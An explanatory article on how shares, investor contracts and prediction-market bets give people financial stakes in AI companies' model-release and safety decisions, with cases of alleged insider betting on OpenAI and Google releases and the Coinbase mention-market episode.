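# Financial stakes in AI companies and their effect on safety decisions

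## Who has money riding on an AI company's decisions

Companies that build advanced AI models decide several times a year whether a new model is ready for the public. Before a release, they usually test the model for faults and dangerous abilities, and they publish the results and the model's risks in a document called a system card or model card. A safety decision is a choice to test, delay, restrict, withhold or report on a model because of the harm it might do. Many of the people who make these decisions, and many outside observers, have a financial stake, which is a position whose value depends on what the company does. The stake can be a share, an option, a payment promised in an investment contract, or a bet.

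These stakes became larger and easier to acquire in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November, and anyone with a few dollars can bet online on when a company will release its next model. Someone who earns more if a model is released by a certain date has a reason to meet that date even if testing isn't finished. It is less clear whether that incentive is ever strong enough to change a decision, which depends on who holds the stake and what other pressures favor the same decision.

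### The holders

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, so it pays off only if the share's market price rises above that. Companies promise employees shares and options over a period of years, and these vest when they become the employee's own.

Founders usually hold the most per person. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders held between 237 and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion on the second day of trading. Each had also sold about $280 million of stock in the initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public. At 240 million shares, a one-dollar move in the price changes a founder's paper wealth by $240 million. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would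 leave each with about 48 million shares. The prospectus, quoted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they wait for a tender offer, in which investors, or sometimes the company itself, buy staff shares at a set price. In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former staff at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). According to the same report, Anthropic's staff had sold less stock earlier in the year than investors were willing to buy, possibly because some expected a better price after the company's IPO.

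After a company goes public, a lock-up stops insiders from selling their shares for a time. At Anthropic it lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, though Canelakes noted that it can end earlier, after particular earnings reports. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), an investor's column in MarketWatch, used the prospectus to show that staff and other insiders apart from the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day, and more on fixed dates and after each set of results. Lock-ups matter because they tie insiders' interest in the share price to particular dates. An employee who can first sell in spring, for example, has an interest in good news coming out before then.

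Private investors buy in before a company lists and hope to sell later at a higher valuation. Iconiq, an investment firm, has invested more than $6 billion in Anthropic since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Public shareholders buy on the exchange and have the least say, since the founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote at Anthropic. The company is also a public benefit corporation, with a legal duty to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock lower for that reason.

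Cloud partners have a more complicated stake because they supply the computing power, own part of the company and sometimes lend to it. Amazon and Google together hold about $316 billion of Anthropic, more than twice the founders' combined holding. Changes in Anthropic's valuation also affect Amazon's reported profits. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Exhibits to the IPO filing show that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and that Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, so outsiders cannot tell how close any given release would bring it to receiving Google's money.

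People with no connection to an AI company can bet on its decisions through prediction markets. Traders there buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, often one dollar, if a stated event happens. A price of 40 cents means, roughly, that traders put the chance at 40%. A release contract pays if a named model comes out by a stated date, and traders have bet on OpenAI and Google releases this way. The bets become a problem when the bettor is an insider, someone who knows the company's decision or can influence it before the public learns of it.

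The table sets out what each group would usually gain or lose.

| Holder | Model ships early | Model ships late | Company withholds model | Model gets another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and employees | Revenue arrives sooner; the gain is greatest just before a chance to sell | A rival may get ahead, and a sale may fall in a weak period | They lose the model's sales but may gain a name for care | A grander name may attract buyers; a higher risk rating may bring restrictions |
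| Private investors | A stronger case for a higher valuation at the next funding round | The round or the listing may slip | Lower expected return | A contract payment may turn on whether the model meets a definition |
| Public shareholders | The price may rise on expected sales | The price may fall, most of all if the delay is a surprise | Lower sales, but also less exposure to an accident | Small effect unless the label changes who may buy |
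| Cloud partners | More computing sold; revenue targets come closer | Minimum payments still arrive, but conditional funding waits | They keep the chip rent and lose the growth | Limits on customers also limit computing sales |
| Bettors on "yes" | They win | They lose everything if the date passes | They lose everything | They may lose if the contract names a different model |
| Bettors on "no" | They lose everything | They win if the date passes | They win | They may win on the name alone |

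Bettors are the only holders in the table whose results are all-or-nothing. A shareholder who waits three weeks for a release loses very little if the model is good, but a bettor who bet on an earlier release loses the whole sum if the contract expires in the meantime. Bettors are also the only holders for whom a product's name can matter more than the product itself.

### A decision rule

A simple inequality shows when a stake of this kind can change a choice. A decision-maker ships now, without further testing, if

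s + r > k × Δp × H

Here s is the private gain tied to the release date, and r is the revenue from earlier release. On the other side, Δp is how much more testing would reduce the chance of serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and k is the share of it that the decision-maker bears. The values of s, r and k must all be measured for the same person. For an executive who owns 1% of the company, r is 1% of the additional revenue, and k is 1% of the share of the harm that the company would bear. Ordinary shareholdings therefore count in r and k, while s includes only gains that depend on the date itself, such as a bonus, a bet or a chance to sell.

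Suppose an executive owns 1% of a company and alone decides when it releases a model (all numbers here are invented). Six more weeks of testing would lower the chance of a serious accident by half a percentage point (Δp = 0.005). The accident would do $10 billion of harm, so the testing would avoid $50 million of expected harm. The company would bear 40% of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, and the executive would bear 1% of the company's share, so k = 0.004 and the right-hand side is $200,000. Releasing now would earn the company an extra $15 million in profit, so r = $150,000.

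| Invented case | s + r | k × Δp × H | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private stake | $150,000 | $200,000 | Test |
| A release contract that pays $10,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 | Test |
| A $100,000 bonus for release this quarter | $250,000 | $200,000 | Ship |
| The same bonus, with $30 million of additional revenue | $400,000 | $200,000 | Ship, as with no bonus |
| The same bonus, with the company bearing 80% of the harm | $250,000 | $400,000 | Test |

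The stake changes the decision only when the cost of the risk lies between r and r + s. In the basic case, the stake has to exceed $50,000, so the $10,000 bet is too small. With $30 million of revenue, the bonus makes no difference because the executive would ship anyway. That case is also the most troubling one in the table for anyone outside the company. The expected harm of $50 million exceeds the revenue, yet the executive would ship the model even with no private stake, because so little of the harm falls on the executive.

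The more of the company someone owns, the larger a payment tied to the release date must be to change their decision. A founder with 10% of the same company has ten times as much to gain or lose from the release itself, so the payment must exceed $500,000. For an employee with 0.01%, the threshold is $500, and the $10,000 bet is twenty times that. A small bet is therefore most dangerous when the person who holds it owns little of the company but can still change the date or pick the name.

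The rule is crude. Nobody knows Δp in advance, and a person with a bonus at stake may sincerely come to believe that more testing would find nothing. The rule also has no separate term for conscience, so someone who cares about harm to strangers will act as though k were higher than any lawsuit would make it.

### When a stake rewards caution

Under the inequality, financial stakes can also favor safety. Liability, lost customers and a damaged reputation all raise k, and shareholders bear those losses. An accident that halved Anthropic's share price from $85 would cost each founder about $10 billion on paper, far more than any plausible bonus for speed. The private gain can also change sign. Someone who has bet that a model will miss its release date earns money from a delay, whether or not there is a safety reason for it.

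Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 to about 40 organizations for defensive cybersecurity work, is a possible example of profitable restraint. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, said the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who are also potential customers. Richard Whaling of the security startup Charlemagne Labs gave a less flattering explanation in the same article. He shared the worry about misuse but thought it likely that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so large a model widely. If so, Anthropic gave up little revenue by holding the model back.

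Restraint can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. So losing customers raises k only when those customers object to the harm rather than to the precaution.

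The financial incentive for caution also weakens as the possible harm grows, so share ownership is a better guard against a product failure than against a disaster. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and its shareholders cannot lose more than their shares. With a market value of $1.1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's after the IPO, a company that caused $5 trillion of damage could bear at most 22% of it. Insurance might not cover the rest, since Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That omission is consistent with the purpose of a prospectus, which is to describe the risks to investors.

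### Three tests

When people have a financial stake in a company that makes a hasty decision, the stake may not have caused the decision. Three questions help to tell whether it did.

The effect of a financial stake depends partly on whether its holder has any say in the decision. A trader with no access to the company may want an early release but can do nothing to bring it about. A company can also try to give part of the decision to people without a stake. At Anthropic, a trust generally elects a majority of the board, and the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". This separation is incomplete if Mowshowitz is right in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Influence matters as well as formal authority, since an investor who can refuse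 the next round of funding may shape a release without voting on it.

Release contracts and deadline bonuses clearly tie the payoff to a date or a label. An unrestricted share mostly does not, since it gains from a good release and loses from a bad one, whenever the release comes. Many contract payments fall in between. Google's conditional funding, for example, depends on revenue, which an early release may bring sooner, but a model that ships early and sells badly unlocks none of that funding. A large holding is therefore weak evidence of a reason to hurry, unless a sale window, an expiry date or a defined term gives the holder one.

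**Would competition alone have produced the same decision?** Under the rule, it would have if r by itself exceeds k × Δp × H, which may often be the case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and argued that companies that slowed down together could gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. His argument implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some of that advantage. Fixed costs add to the pressure. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic owes minimum payments under some of its computing contracts regardless of demand. An idle month is therefore expensive even for a company whose managers hold no bets and expect no bonus.

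Competition is also a convenient excuse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) would not accept it from the company he saw as winning the race. He granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but noted that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The best way to tell whether a financial stake affected a decision is to compare the decision with what a rival without the stake did in the same weeks, or with what the same company did before the stake existed. If the decisions match, the stake probably had little effect.

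## Bets on model release dates at OpenAI and Google

Polymarket and Kalshi are the best-known prediction markets, and Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain. Its traders use pseudonyms, but anyone can see what each account bought, when, and how much it won. Several accounts have done remarkably well on bets about when OpenAI and Google would release products. This is good evidence that some people bet using inside information, but much weaker evidence that a bet has ever changed a company's decision.

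### How a release contract settles

At a price of 40 cents, $1,000 buys 2,500 "yes" contracts on a release, which return $2,500 if they win, a profit of $1,500. The average profit per contract is q − p, where p is the price and q is the true chance of a release by the deadline. Traders who think q is higher than p keep buying, which pushes the price up, so people read the price as a probability. An insider may know q far better than anyone else. If the insider has seen a launch plan that makes release 95% likely, each 40-cent contract is worth 55 cents more than it costs.

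The outcome of a bet depends on what counts as a release. According to terms listed on the data site Struct, Polymarket's contract on whether Gemini 3.0 would be out by November 30, 2025 counted a release only if Google announced the model and opened it to the general public. An open beta or open waitlist counted, but a closed beta or other private access did not. The product also had to be named Gemini 3.0 or be a recognized successor to Gemini 2.0, so a model labeled Gemini 2.5 would not count.

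That wording matters for safety because developers sometimes give a model to a small group first, either to find faults or to keep it from people who might misuse it. If Google had limited Gemini 3.0 to selected testers for those reasons, people who bet "yes" would have lost. Under the same terms, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos would not have counted as a release.

Other contracts depend on how well a model performs. One paid out if any Gemini 3 model reached a stated score by December 31, 2025, on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Accrue's *Google Gemini 3 score on LMArena by December 31?* specifies the ranking with "style control" off, which means the site does not correct for features such as length and formatting. Longer or better-formatted answers could therefore help a model reach the score. A company can also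 enter a version of a model tuned for the leaderboard, as Meta did with Llama 4 in 2025.

The table gives trading totals for three of these contracts, including the LMArena contract as recorded by Struct.

| Polymarket contract | What settles it | Volume | Traders | Average per trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 out by November 30, 2025 | Announced access for the general public | $6 million | 3,568 | about $1,680 |
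| Gemini 3.0 out on November 17, 2025 | The same, on that day only | $497,000 | 448 | about $1,110 |
| A Gemini 3 model scores at least 1500 by December 31, 2025 | LMArena text score, style control off | $485,000 | 821 | about $590 |

The single-day contract, also on Struct, required bettors to pick the exact release date. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, so anyone who had picked the 17th lost their entire stake.

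Some contracts attract almost no money. Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Pro model be released* tracks a 2026 contract with a July 1 deadline, on which "yes" cost 2 cents. Traders had exchanged only $192 in a day, and the market's liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against, was about $4,100. An insider who knew of a surprise launch could in principle have multiplied a stake fifty times, but the stake would have been small, because so few other people were betting that the first sizable purchase would have used up the cheap offers.

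### The trades on OpenAI

In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to the technology news site The Information. The payout added to suspicions that some successful bettors worked at the companies they were betting on, although a well-timed win doesn't prove who placed the bet.

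OpenAI has confirmed one case of insider betting. Early in 2026 Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff that the company had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". WIRED first reported the firing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes its story at length. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets concerned a release date or whether the employee had any say in setting one.

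The WIRED story also described an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, of OpenAI-themed bets since March 2023. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (roughly the blockchain equivalent of accounts) as suspected insider trades, based on account age, trading history and the significance of the sum, among other criteria. The flagged bets concerned the release dates of the video generator Sora, GPT-5 and the ChatGPT browser, as well as Sam Altman's employment as chief executive. In November 2023, two days after Altman lost that job, someone used a new wallet to bet on his return, won more than $16,000 and never bet from it again.

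The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before the browser launch, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of almost $24,000 each.

The method reasonably assumes that someone with inside information is likely to open a new account, make one large bet and then stop trading. Honest people sometimes do the same, and a popular contract attracts many of them. If 2% of the traders on a contract as busy as the one on Gemini 3.0 were newcomers who made a large bet on a hunch, about 70 accounts would look suspicious even with no insiders. One person can also open several wallets, so the number of wallets may exceed the number of people. And public hints often precede a launch, so a well-timed bet may show only that the bettor reads the technology press closely.

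Copying makes the problem worse because a wallet that buys an hour after an insider can look much like the insider's own. Allyn (2026), in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, described how users of prediction-market forums look for large, unusual trades and urge one another to follow them. Professional traders and automated wallets also copy such trades, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*.

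Checking the losing bets would be useful, because if new wallets bet just as heavily on the wrong dates, the winners were probably lucky. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective compared winning and losing bets on military and defense events. It found that more than half of the bets of at least $2,500 placed at 35 cents or less won. If the prices had been fair, no more than about 35% should have. The excess suggests that some bettors knew something the market didn't, but it doesn't identify them. The same calculation for AI release contracts would be more informative than a list of suspicious wallets.

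Still, 13 new wallets arriving together are harder to explain by chance than one lucky winner, and at least one OpenAI employee misused confidential information. Some of the flagged bets probably came from insiders, but the published figures don't allow a good estimate of how many.

### The charges against a Google engineer

A criminal case about Google's search rankings involves much larger sums. On May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed a complaint accusing Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he looked up confidential company data and bet on it through a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon. The account's bets between October 15 and December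 4, 2025, put $2,754,092 at risk and made about $1.2 million.

The data came from Year in Search, Google's annual list of the most popular searches. Edelstein (2026) reports in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* that Spagnuolo allegedly opened the data on October 15, and that AlphaRaccoon placed its first Year in Search bets the next day. On November 27, he allegedly checked again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Kendrick Lamar at the top of the list. The account then bet on d4vd at odds close to zero.

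Some of the profit came from a bet at close to even odds rather than a long shot. *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the complaint, which lists a bet of $613,587 that Pope Leo XIV would not be the most-searched person, at an average price of about 56 cents. Each winning contract at that price earns about 44 cents, so the bet made roughly $480,000.

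In December 2025, before anyone had publicly tied AlphaRaccoon to a Google employee, Gizmodo reported that the account had also won over $150,000 by picking the exact day Google launched Gemini 3.0. But the charges concern the Year in Search bets, and the Gemini win may have come from inside knowledge, rumor or luck. Even if prosecutors are right about who owned the account, nothing in their allegations suggests that Spagnuolo, who worked on information security, could choose a model's launch date.

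The charges against Spagnuolo remain allegations. He entered no plea at his first appearance and left custody on a $2.25 million bond, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*. His lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case on September 2, 2026, the latest reported step. They argued that the law doesn't cover making money from internal information, but did not flatly deny that he had done so, according to WIRED's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

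The lawyers' main argument is that the bets were not "swaps". In US commodities law, a swap can be a contract whose payment depends on an event with possible economic consequences. The lawyers said that if the term covered bets on the most-searched person of the year, a charity raffle would also be a financial instrument. Even if a judge agrees, contracts on AI releases might still qualify as swaps, because the launch of a major model plainly affects revenue and share prices.

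The lawyers also argued that the information had no commercial value to Google. Prosecutors allege that it did, because an early leak could reduce media interest, advertising revenue and the value of a coordinated launch, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). A similar argument would apply to a secret model release, and would probably be stronger.

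The defense may have a better chance on jurisdiction. Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen who traded from Zurich on a platform that bars US users. The law firm Akin considered this a harder case for the government than an earlier prosecution over foreign trades, because the government has not alleged that any party to the contracts was in the United States.

### Knowing a date and moving it

Every insider in these cases, proven or suspected, profited from inside information. No case shows that anyone changed a release date to win a bet. Changing an event to win a bet on it is called outcome manipulation, and the clearest example comes from an earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange.

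An insider who bets on knowledge of a release date would prefer that the date already be fixed. The GPT-5.2 bets and the browser bets came within days of launch, when there was probably little left to decide. Google had also released Gemini 3 about three weeks before GPT-5.2, which gave OpenAI a strong competitive reason to release its model in December and could easily explain the date on its own.

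The conflict of interest can begin after the bet, though. Suppose an engineer uses confidential information on Monday to bet that a model will launch on Thursday as planned, and a tester finds a fault on Tuesday. The engineer now has a financial stake in a safety decision and a reason to call the fault minor, even if they never intended to influence the launch.

The sums look small compared with employees' shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, one millionth of the company is worth $852,000. The average GPT-5.2 winner made about 0.4% of that.

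But under the decision rule, a bet only has to outweigh what its holder expects to lose from a hasty release, which is a small part of the value of their shares. Suppose, using invented figures, that another week of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident by half a percentage point, and that the accident would take 10% off the share price. For an employee with that $852,000 in shares, the testing is worth 0.005 × $85,200, or about $430. The $3,250 bet is worth more than seven times as much.

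Fear of dismissal is a stronger deterrent. If getting caught would cost the employee $1 million in future pay and unvested shares, even a 1% chance of detection is an expected loss of $10,000, three times the winnings. But it would take a much higher risk of detection to deter someone who could make $1.2 million, as AlphaRaccoon did. That is probably more than a year's pay for most engineers at Google.

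### The case for letting insiders bet

Supporters of insider betting argue that it informs the public sooner. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. One defender of AlphaRaccoon wrote on X, "People bet to learn when it's released. Someone just told them." When someone with good information buys, the price becomes more accurate, and everyone can see it. A business deciding which model to build on, for instance, might benefit from learning that a better one is two days away.

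Critics reply that the insider's profit comes from other bettors, and that the insider may have no right to share the information. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warned that copycat trades can broadcast signs of a coming military operation. Leaking a model launch is far less dangerous, but it can help a rival, and the public gains little from learning a release date two days early.

The more serious objection is that a bet on a release date rewards people who can influence the date as well as people who know something about it, and observers can't tell from the price which kind of person is buying. A rise from 40 cents to 95 could come from a buyer who has seen a finished safety review or from one who has decided to skip the review.

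The defense would be more persuasive for facts that a company conceals, such as an alarming test result. Even then, an insider earns the most by staying quiet until they have finished buying. An employee who wants the public to know could instead tell a regulator or a journalist, and would then have no financial reason to wait.

### The rules on insider betting

The platforms have moved away from Coplan's earlier position. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* that Polymarket recently rewrote its rules to bar users from trading on a contract if they may hold confidential information about it or could influence its outcome. The ban on people with influence matters most for safety because it covers an executive who sets a release date, even if the executive uses no confidential information. This ban is hard to enforce when accounts are pseudonymous.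 Polymarket points out that blockchain trades leave a trail, and investigators did follow one to Spagnuolo, but only after the bets had paid out.

Kalshi, which operates under US regulation, also bans insider trading. Its staff search social media and employment records for links between bettors and events. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). The increase may reflect closer monitoring, more insider betting or more customers.

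The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), relies on the Commodity Exchange Act in these cases. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that section 6(c)(1) of the act prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with swaps, futures and commodity sales. An employee who secretly uses an employer's confidential information to bet can violate that ban by breaching a duty to the employer. The CFTC filed its own civil case against Spagnuolo and is seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, fines and a trading ban, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts* (2026).

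The extent of the CFTC's authority is still in dispute. Many states regard prediction markets as gambling and want to regulate them under state law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin refused to block Wisconsin's enforcement action while the case continues, finding that the CFTC had not shown it was likely to win. *A Swap By Any Other Name, Part II* (Jacobs, 2026) describes federal appeals judges as skeptical of Kalshi's claim that its sports contracts are swaps.

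The same question arises in the prosecution of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a former special forces soldier accused of winning more than $400,000 by betting on an operation he took part in, the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In October, a Manhattan judge was weighing whether Van Dyke's bet was insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). If courts decide that such bets are not swaps, prosecutors may lose the commodities charges, but they would still have the wire fraud charges they have brought in both cases.

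Members of Congress were threatening a crackdown in May 2026, according to ABC News, but both prosecutions rely on laws that predate the boom in these markets.

AI companies mostly rely on their own policies. OpenAI forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, and explicitly includes prediction markets in the ban. Google called Spagnuolo's alleged bets "a serious breach of our policies" and put him on leave, though it also said he had used a tool available to all employees. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* advises companies to update their codes of conduct and training and restrict who can see sensitive information.

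To enforce a rule against betting with confidential information, the company has to show what the employee knew. A ban on all staff bets about the company's own products would be easier to enforce. It would also cover an employee who had no confidential information when placing the bet but later took part in the release decision.

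## The Coinbase earnings call: deciding the outcome of a bet

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, decided the outcome of other people's bets at the end of an earnings call on October 30, 2025. He told listeners he had been a little distracted because he was following a prediction market on what Coinbase would say, and then added "the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking, and Web3" (Ha, 2025, *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong trolls the prediction markets*).

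Kalshi and Polymarket both ran "mention markets" on the call, where people bet on whether someone will say a listed word during an event. Bettors had put about $84,000 into Kalshi's market and $4,000 into Polymarket's, according to CryptoSlate. A word counted in any context, so both platforms paid the people who had bet "yes" on the words in Armstrong's list.

Armstrong wrote on X that the remark was spontaneous and that someone on his team had posted a link to the market in a chat. Polymarket jokingly called it "diabolical work" in a public post. Coinbase had invested in both platforms. Jeff Dorman of the investment firm Arca objected that the head of a leading company had openly manipulated a market. A critic quoted by S&P Global (2026) wanted Coinbase's board to raise the matter with Armstrong.

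DL News reported that it was unclear whether any Coinbase staff had bet on the call, and there is no sign that Armstrong had. Coinbase told S&P Global that it bars all employees from betting on anything involving information about the company. But Armstrong could decide the outcome without placing a bet, so a ban on betting would not have stopped him.

### Why a bettor would change the outcome

Some companies run internal prediction markets in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. The same employees may be able to speed the project up or slow it down. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyzes what happens when bettors can affect the outcome.

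In their model, each trader chooses how many contracts to hold and how hard to push the outcome. The push, m, is positive if it favors success and negative if it favors failure. If π is the trader's estimate of the chance of success, then

log(π / (1 − π)) = log odds from the trader's initial belief + evidence + the sum of everyone's pushes

The same push therefore changes the probability most when the outcome is uncertain. A push of 0.5 raises a 50% chance to about 62%, but a 10% chance only to about 15%.

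Pushing costs c(m), and each additional push costs more than the one before. A trader keeps pushing until a little more would cost as much as it is worth. With the authors' assumptions about risk, that point comes when

c′(m) = (π − p) / A

Here c′(m) is the cost of a slight additional push, p is the market price, and A measures how much the trader dislikes risk. Traders who think success is more likely than the price implies buy "yes" contracts and then help the project, while those who think it is less likely bet against the project and obstruct it. Traders push harder the further their estimates are from the price.

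These efforts partly cancel out, so some of the work is wasted, but they don't usually cancel completely. Suppose two traders dislike risk equally and the price is 20 cents. If the optimist puts the chance of success at 50%, the model implies that the pessimist puts it at about 6%. The optimist is 30 points from the price and the pessimist only 14, so the optimist pushes harder. On net, the bets raise the chance of success when it looks low and reduce it when it looks high.

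Traders who expect manipulation factor it into the price. If outsiders think an AI model has a 40% chance of release by Friday but know that a bettor will raise that chance to 70%, they will pay up to 70 cents for a contract, which leaves the bettor little or no profit. This requires traders to know who can affect the outcome, as everyone does in the theoretical model. A release manager with a pseudonymous Polymarket account could buy at 40 cents before anyone suspected.

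*Trading On A Rigged Game*, a later paper by Chakraborty and Das, models a market in which some people affect the outcome but don't bet. When such people are common, prices still carry useful information. Most AI releases fit this case because they depend on many people's work. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that internal markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries forecast reasonably well, even though few people traded and some may have had ulterior motives. The stakes were small, though, so the study doesn't show what effect a large bet would have.

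### The arithmetic of a release contract

Suppose an employee buys N contracts on a model's release, each paying $1 if the model is out by Friday. The employee can raise the chance of release by Δ, at a personal cost C. That cost includes the effort, the risk of getting caught and whatever harm from a hasty release the employee would bear. Acting adds N × Δ to the expected winnings, so it pays when

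N × Δ > C

With 10,000 contracts and a Δ of 0.3, acting is worth $3,000. The inequality leaves out the price of the contracts because the employee has already spent that money.

The price does limit how many contracts the employee can buy, because each purchase pushes it up. A formula from the prediction site Manifold, set out by Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, shows how quickly this happens. An automated trader holds y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, and the price of "yes" is n / (n + y). Someone who spends x dollars on "yes" receives

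x × (n + x + y) / (n + x) contracts

Suppose the automated trader starts with 6,000 "yes" and 4,000 "no" contracts, so the price is 40 cents and its holdings are worth $4,800. For comparison, Struct listed $5,677 of liquidity in mid-2026 for a Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by the end of the year. Polymarket matches buyers with sellers instead of using this formula, but a buyer there also runs out of cheap offers.

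| Spent on "yes" | Contracts bought | Average price | Price afterward | Profit if the model ships | Expected profit at a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 4,000 | 50¢ | 60¢ | $2,000 | $800 |
| $6,000 | 9,600 | 62.5¢ | 81¢ | $3,600 | $720 |
| $20,000 | 25,000 | 80¢ | 96¢ | $5,000 | −$2,500 |

A bettor who planned to raise the chance of release from 40% to 70% could expect to make at most about $910 by spending roughly $3,500. Even someone who could guarantee the release would make less than $6,000, and few people would risk a job at an AI company for that amount.

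The temptation is greater for someone who has already bought. An employee who bet $6,000 on a hunch holds 9,600 contracts, so raising the chance of winning by 30 percentage points adds $2,880 to the bet's expected value, about three times the best expected profit from planning the scheme in advance. A thin market is therefore better at deterring planned schemes than at stopping bettors from protecting bets they already hold.

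### Rank, influence and the cost of getting caught

A junior employee usually has little effect on a launch date. A release manager can change the order of tests or decide which faults must be fixed first. A chief executive can often choose the date, but has far more to lose. The figures below are invented, and C is the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing the amount in the second column.

| Bettor | Loss if caught | C | Δ | Contracts needed | Cost at 40¢ each |
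|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior employee | $1 million | $10,000 | 0.02 | 500,000 | $200,000 |
| Release manager | $4 million | $40,000 | 0.4 | 100,000 | $40,000 |
| Chief executive | $500 million | $5 million | 0.8 | 6.25 million | $2.5 million |

On these numbers, the release manager is the most likely to manipulate the outcome. Armstrong's case was unusual because his Δ was close to 1 and saying five words took almost no effort. An AI release involves much more work and many more witnesses.

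Delaying a release is often easier than speeding it up. A junior tester can rarely make a model ready sooner, but might delay it by a week by falsely reporting a serious fault. If the report raised the chance of missing the deadline by 30 percentage points, the tester would need only about 33,000 "no" contracts. A false alarm is less dangerous than a skipped test, although it could make managers slower to believe the next genuine warning.

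The case of George Santos, a former member of Congress, illustrates the penalties. In February 2026 he traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. He first bet that he would, and made roughly $3,500 after asking his followers what to wear. After bad weather disrupted his journey, he spent more than $8,500 on over 23,000 "no" contracts while still telling people that he would attend. His flight and train tickets had already been canceled, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Kalshi CEO clashes with disgraced former Congressman George Santos*.

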